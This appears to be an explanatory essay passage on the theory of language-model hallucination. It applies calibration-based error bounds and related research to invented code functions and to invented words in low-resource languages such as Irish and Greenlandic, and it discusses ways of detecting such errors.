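A calibrated model's probabilities match how often things happen. For example, if a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. The theorem needs only a weak form of calibration, which compares how often answers to which the model assigns a high probability appear in the training text and in the model's own output. The table assumes that these two frequencies match (δ = 0), that 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, and that each question has 364 wrong answers.

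| Training examples | Calculation (%) | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 20 − 0.5 − 1.5 | 18.0% |
| 1 million | 20 − 0.5 − 11.8 | 7.7% |
| 10,000 | 20 − 0.5 − 90.3 | none, since the result is below zero |

Kalai and colleagues also prove that, with 100 million examples, a calibrated model could keep its error rate to about 20.1%, so the bound is close to the best such a model can do. With fewer than about 8,000 examples, the formula gives no minimum error rate, even if every fact occurs only once. It is therefore least informative for small collections of facts, such as the technical terms of a language with little text.

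In the theorem, facts that occur once serve only to estimate how many are missing. The theorem does not imply that a model can't remember a fact it saw once. GPT-4o's failures on functions that occur up to ten times must therefore have some further cause, such as imperfect learning.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the training text has no errors and that each question has one correct answer, which can be written in only one way. It also assumes that each answer is random and independent of the others. Birthdays come close to this, but function names don't, because a programmer who has seen `to_json` and `to_stata` has good reason to expect `to_csv`.

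Function names also have fewer plausible alternatives. Suppose the pandas function that saves a table as CSV had five sensible names: `to_csv`, `write_csv`, `save_csv`, `export_csv` and `dump_csv`. With only four wrong answers, the term 2/E is 50%, and the minimum error rate in the table would disappear. The theorem's numbers therefore don't apply to functions, but the idea behind it still does, because no pattern determines every name.

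Kalai and colleagues also reject the idea that models go wrong because they write one word at a time and get stuck with a bad beginning. They consider writing this way no more important than the fact that people speak one word at a time. Spracklen gives the explanation more weight, describing models whose earlier words leave them no good way to continue.

Kalai and colleagues' theory also accounts for some bad grammar. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", it can use only the words "out of". If the two openings are equally common and the only choices are "her mind" and "his mind", the model must be wrong at least half the time. The pronoun at the start shows which choice is right, but the model is too simple to use it. Kalai and colleagues treat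 errors copied from faulty training text as a separate cause, which would cover "vegetative electron microscopy".

### Replies to the theory

The theorem applies to base models, which have learned only to predict text. Kalai and colleagues don't think hallucination is inevitable after that stage. A program could answer some questions with a database and a calculator, say "I don't know" to every other question, and never invent anything. They blame the persistence of hallucination partly on tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance, including nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed. The prompt in the Irish study had a similar effect, because it didn't allow the model to leave a word untranslated.

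*Paper close reading why language models hallucinate*, a LessWrong post about the paper's abstract and introduction, doubts that purely random facts are the reason for hallucination. It also asks why leading models hallucinate less as their scores rise if developers train them to do well on tests that reward guessing. Using the paper's prompt, the post's author asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 for Kalai's birthday, and both said they didn't know. DeepSeek's chatbot gave a wrong date three times in a row, but said it didn't know when the author explicitly offered that option. Replies to a single question are weak evidence, but they fit the view that later training can teach a model to abstain.

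Another objection in the post is that the people or programs that grade answers during training can also be wrong, and may reward a plausible falsehood. This matters more for small languages, because such mistakes seem especially likely if a grader has to judge Greenlandic without knowing it.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship by training very simple models on 10,000 facts about films, such as who acted in a film and who directed it. As the share of facts that occurred only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. This increase agrees with the theorem. The share of false statements rose only about half as much as the share of facts that occurred once, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because the models also became less well calibrated.

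Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned larger models on made-up biographies. For one small model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut false statements by about 40%. But late repetition increased false statements in two versions of GPT-2, which is closer in design to most chatbots, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%. They tested only facts with a fixed structure and left open whether such repetition would harm a model's ability to learn rules. That would be a serious drawback in a language like Irish, where a model needs both facts and rules.

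Two later papers suggest that the problem doesn't depend on calibration or missing facts. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that, under the earlier paper's main assumptions, a model that produces statements outside its training text will very probably produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. More training text alone can't prevent this as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

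*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that has seen every fact but has limited memory. If the facts follow no pattern, the model has to store enough about each one to tell it from the false alternatives. To accept every real item and only one false item in a million, it needs at least 20 bits per real item. For the 857,000 names on PyPI, that is about 2 megabytes.

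That is tiny for a model with billions of parameters, so lack of space alone probably doesn't explain why large models invent packages. But the same parameters also store functions, words and birthdays. Xu and colleagues show that learning rules and remembering facts compete for a model's limited capacity, and that they compete less in larger models.

### Words are facts too

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes the same division as one between arbitrary facts, which a model has to observe, and systematic facts, which follow from rules. Code and human languages contain both kinds. In code, the rule for closing a bracket is systematic, while the name `to_csv` is largely arbitrary. In Irish, the rule for choosing between -ann and -eann is systematic, but nothing about a tractor makes *tarracóir* the right word for it.

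Irish plurals show that parts of grammar can be arbitrary too. A model can learn every plural ending, such as -acha, -anna and -í, without learning which one a rare noun takes. "Spelling and grammar" is therefore too broad a label for what a model can learn from patterns. English also has exceptions, but the best-known ones, such as "went", appear constantly in training text.

The theory therefore supports comparing most invented Irish words to invented functions, because in both the model had learned the pattern but not the item. The comparison fails for wrong cases and missing agreement, which resemble syntax errors. Models can learn the rules for case and agreement, but only from enough examples, which the South Sámi translator evidently lacked.

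Xu and colleagues describe hallucination as "unwanted generalization", in which a model's confidence in facts it has seen spreads to falsehoods it hasn't seen. This description connects the theory with the argument for a single failure. A model extends a pattern whether or not the next case follows it, and this goes wrong in the arbitrary cases.

The formal analysis considers only plausible answers, which also makes it fit small languages less well. Kalai and colleagues leave out nonsense because the best models rarely produce it. That is true of English, but the South Sámi translator, admittedly a different kind of system, produced the nonsense word *biegkemeurhkedh*. Kalai and colleagues note that their main result also holds if nonsense counts as an error.

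Researchers don't agree on how to classify the inventions. Miranda-Pena and colleagues treat an invented function as a factual error about the outside world, while Castilho and colleagues treat an invented word as a failure to stay faithful to the text the user wanted translated.

The factual description seems better for both. The problem with *blaide* is that Irish speakers say *lanna*, which is a fact about Irish just as the method name `to_csv` is a fact about pandas. *Blaide* doesn't contradict the English word "blades", and a reader may well recover that meaning from it.

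### If a language has no registry

Perhaps a well-formed new word is not an error if readers understand it. Castilho and colleagues' terminology allows for this view. They call inventions that follow the rules of Irish "confabulations", and cite researchers who think confabulations can be useful.

The mathematics assumes something much more like a registry. Das and Srivastava explain that the original theory, by Kalai and Vempala, counts a statement as a fact if it belongs to the source of the training text and as a hallucination if it doesn't, regardless of its meaning. The theory also assumes that facts are rare among all possible statements, and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be a fact.

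Those assumptions suit birthdays but not English words. GPT-2's training text contained neither "Swissified" nor "watchmakers's", but "Swissified" is a far more plausible word. English speakers can form acceptable new words from almost any name. A theory that treats every unseen word as equally doubtful can't distinguish a good coinage from a malformed one.

Whether readers understand an invented word is a stricter test than whether it is well formed. *Laigeas* and *biegkemeurhkedh* fail this test, and *gaothmhoill* follows the rules but misleads Irish readers. Castilho and colleagues judged only whether each word was well formed, so the 36 words that followed the rules can't all be counted as successful coinages.

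A researcher could show Irish speakers the sentences without the English originals and ask what the words mean. The results would need careful interpretation, because nearly all Irish speakers also know English. Someone may understand *blaide* only because they recognize "blade" in it.

Many of the inventions also compete with an established word. *Tripléid* is easy to understand, but Irish already has *tríríní* for "triplets", and a student who learns *tripléid* may not recognise *tríríní* in a textbook. That is a drawback, but it doesn't prove that the new word is wrong, since *zú* is now in the dictionary although Irish already had a phrase for "zoo". Linguists can consider such replacements harmful without denying that the new words exist.

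Speakers adopted *zú*, but they have not adopted *blaide*. A person who asks for a translation of "blades" wants the word that Irish speakers use now. If the translation gives *blaide* without comment, the reader will take it for that word and be misled, even if speakers adopt it later. Labelling it as a suggested new term would remove most of this objection.

The argument that human languages have no registry of valid words is strongest when an invented word doesn't replace an existing one. Irish has no official term for three of the 73 inventions, including *micririaltóir* ("microcontroller"), and no single verb equivalent to *tendeann* ("tends"). Even if speakers accepted these four, and a few more that merely lack an official equivalent, most of the 73 would still be mistakes.

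### Running the code and reading the translation

Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, argues that invented functions and libraries are the least harmful things a model can make up. Anyone who runs the code gets an error at once, and can fix it or give it back to the model to fix. To find an invention in ordinary prose, a reader has to read critically and be good at checking facts. Willison says the real danger in code is a mistake that causes no error when the code runs.

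This is largely right about functions, since agents can fix many such errors themselves. Less harmful errors can still waste time if they are frequent. Miranda-Pena and colleagues found that six older models used nonexistent library features in 8.1% to 40% of their answers to problems that required libraries.

Willison's argument is weaker for packages, because once an attacker has registered an invented name (slopsquatting), installing the package no longer produces an error. Running a program is usually a safe way to find out whether a function exists, but a programmer should check an unfamiliar package before installing it.

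Readers of an unfamiliar language have no test equivalent to running code. A spellchecker comes closest, where one exists, but it also flags names and good new words, and it accepts real words used with the wrong meaning, like the "autumn" in the North Sámi *Alice in Wonderland*.

Translating the text back into English may be an unreliable check, because the model doing it may know the language no better than the one that wrote the text. Gpt-oss-120b usually misread the correct Irish word for "tractor", so a reader using it to check a good translation might have concluded that the text was about thieves or rabbits. A model could also translate its own invented word back as "tractor", making the mistake look correct.

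Asking a model the same question twice is more promising. Kalai and colleagues (2026) tried this on 4,326 factual questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and gave no final answer if they didn't. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones.

Someone who knows no Irish could use a version of this check, because *tráchtóir* and *traicéad* are visibly different words. It would raise some false alarms, because Irish has synonyms and changes the beginnings of words. It would also miss inventions that a model uses consistently, such as *gaothchumhachta*. The check has the same weakness in code, where models often repeat an invented package name every time.

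Running code can also help during training. Developers can automatically run huge numbers of programs and train a model on the results, penalizing it for calling functions that don't exist. This may be one reason OpenAI's newer models invent far fewer functions. Developers can't test Greenlandic sentences this way. They can hire speakers to judge them, but Greenlandic has few speakers, and they work much more slowly than a computer.

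Invented words also tend to be harder for the user to catch than invented names in code. A programmer who has never used pandas can still run a pandas script and see the error. People often ask a model to write Greenlandic because they can't write it themselves, so the first person able to notice an invented word may be a stranger who reads the page months later.
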